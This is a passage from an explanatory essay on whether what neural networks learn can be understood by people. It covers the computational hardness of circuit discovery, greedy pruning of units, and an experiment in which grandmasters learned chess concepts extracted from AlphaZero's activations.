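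Krenn first suspected a bug in one of the designs, because the state it produced seemed impossible to make with the parts available. He then found that the design made the paths of photons from different crystals overlap, so that nobody could tell which crystal a photon had come from, and this uncertainty linked the photons together. In 2017 the group published this as a general method. A design that had at first looked alien turned out to contain an idea that can be explained in a sentence. One success doesn't show that every such design contains an idea people can understand, and there may be more that don't as programs search larger spaces.

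### Hard in the worst case

A different argument for lasting limits comes from mathematics. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computation it takes to find a circuit in an ordinary layered network. A typical problem is to decide, given a network, an input and a number k, whether some set of at most k units gives the same output as the whole network.

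One can quickly check a proposed set by switching off the other units and running what is left, but finding a set may be slow. There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 units out of 1,000, so nobody can try them all.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that many problems of this kind are intractable. Unless P equals NP, which nobody has proved or disproved, no method can solve them for every network in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Many of them remain intractable even if we accept an approximate answer or limit certain properties of the network or the circuit. They also found some less ambitious questions about circuits that a computer can answer efficiently.

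These theorems are about the worst case. Such proofs take a kind of logic puzzle already known to be hard and give a recipe for turning any puzzle of that kind into the weights of a network that has a small circuit exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding such circuits would therefore solve all the puzzles quickly too. But these weights come from the recipe, and no one has shown that gradient descent on text or photographs would ever produce anything like them.

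Sudoku is also intractable in this sense on grids of unlimited size, yet an ordinary laptop solves newspaper puzzles at once. Those puzzles are small, and their setters choose them so that a person can make progress by reasoning. Training might similarly favour networks that are easy cases. The theorems don't settle whether it does, and nobody has proved it.

In practice, researchers settle for a circuit that may not be the smallest. They can switch off one unit at a time, keep it off if the network's answer doesn't change, and go on until every remaining unit is needed. For 1,000 units this takes at most about 500,000 tests, which a computer can easily run. But the result depends on the order in which they test the units. In the exclusive-or network with four units in its first layer, the method ends with one pair or the other, depending on which unit they try first. Adolfi and colleagues'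 results suggest that researchers will often have to accept a compromise of this sort.

The network that ARC failed to explain shows that the search for circuits may have little to do with the real difficulty. It has only 16 units, so a computer can test all 65,536 possible sets of them in moments. ARC could therefore solve a problem that is intractable in general and learn which units are needed, but it would be hardly any closer to knowing why they pick out the second-largest number.

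### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If trained networks contained only procedures and concepts that people cannot grasp, attempts to teach people something found inside one should fail. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut et al., 2025) describes such an attempt. AlphaZero is a demanding test because nothing in its training required it to represent the board as people do.

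They first looked for concepts in its activations. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares a line of play that it prefers with others that it rejects. Write z⁺ for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. The researchers searched for a list of numbers v, most of them zero, such that:

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A list that satisfies this condition over a set of positions picks out something that the preferred lines have more of. It has no name, and at this stage nobody knows whether it means anything to people.

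The researchers then filtered the candidates. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions where the concept was prominent. They kept the concept if this version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test whether the concept was new, they compared how well activations from AlphaZero's games and from human games could reconstruct v, and kept the concept if those from human games did so less well.

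Four leading grandmasters took part in the last stage. Each tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied positions along with AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set.

Only four players took part, so all of them would have improved by chance one time in sixteen if the examples had made no difference and each player had been equally likely to do better or worse. Some of the gain may also have come from getting used to this type of puzzle. But the players were already among the best in the world and had little to gain from an afternoon of ordinary practice, so the result is more impressive than the same gain would be in beginners.

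AlphaZero had learned things that people apparently had not, and a person could grasp at least some of them once somebody had found them and chosen good examples. This is a difficulty for the view that what networks learn is in principle foreign to human minds. The examples came from AlphaZero's activations, so nothing in its design plans would have supplied them.

The players learned to recognise a kind of position and the sort of move it calls for, but not how AlphaZero's weights detect such positions or how it combines one concept with the next. They would be no better than before at saying which weights to change. Similarly, a pupil can pick up a teacher's judgement without either being able to explain it.

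The filtering also limits what anyone can infer about the rest of the network. The researchers discarded the concepts that the weaker version of AlphaZero failed to learn and never showed them to the grandmasters. Some may have been noise, but others may have been ideas that only a stronger player could use, or that a person could not learn from any number of examples.
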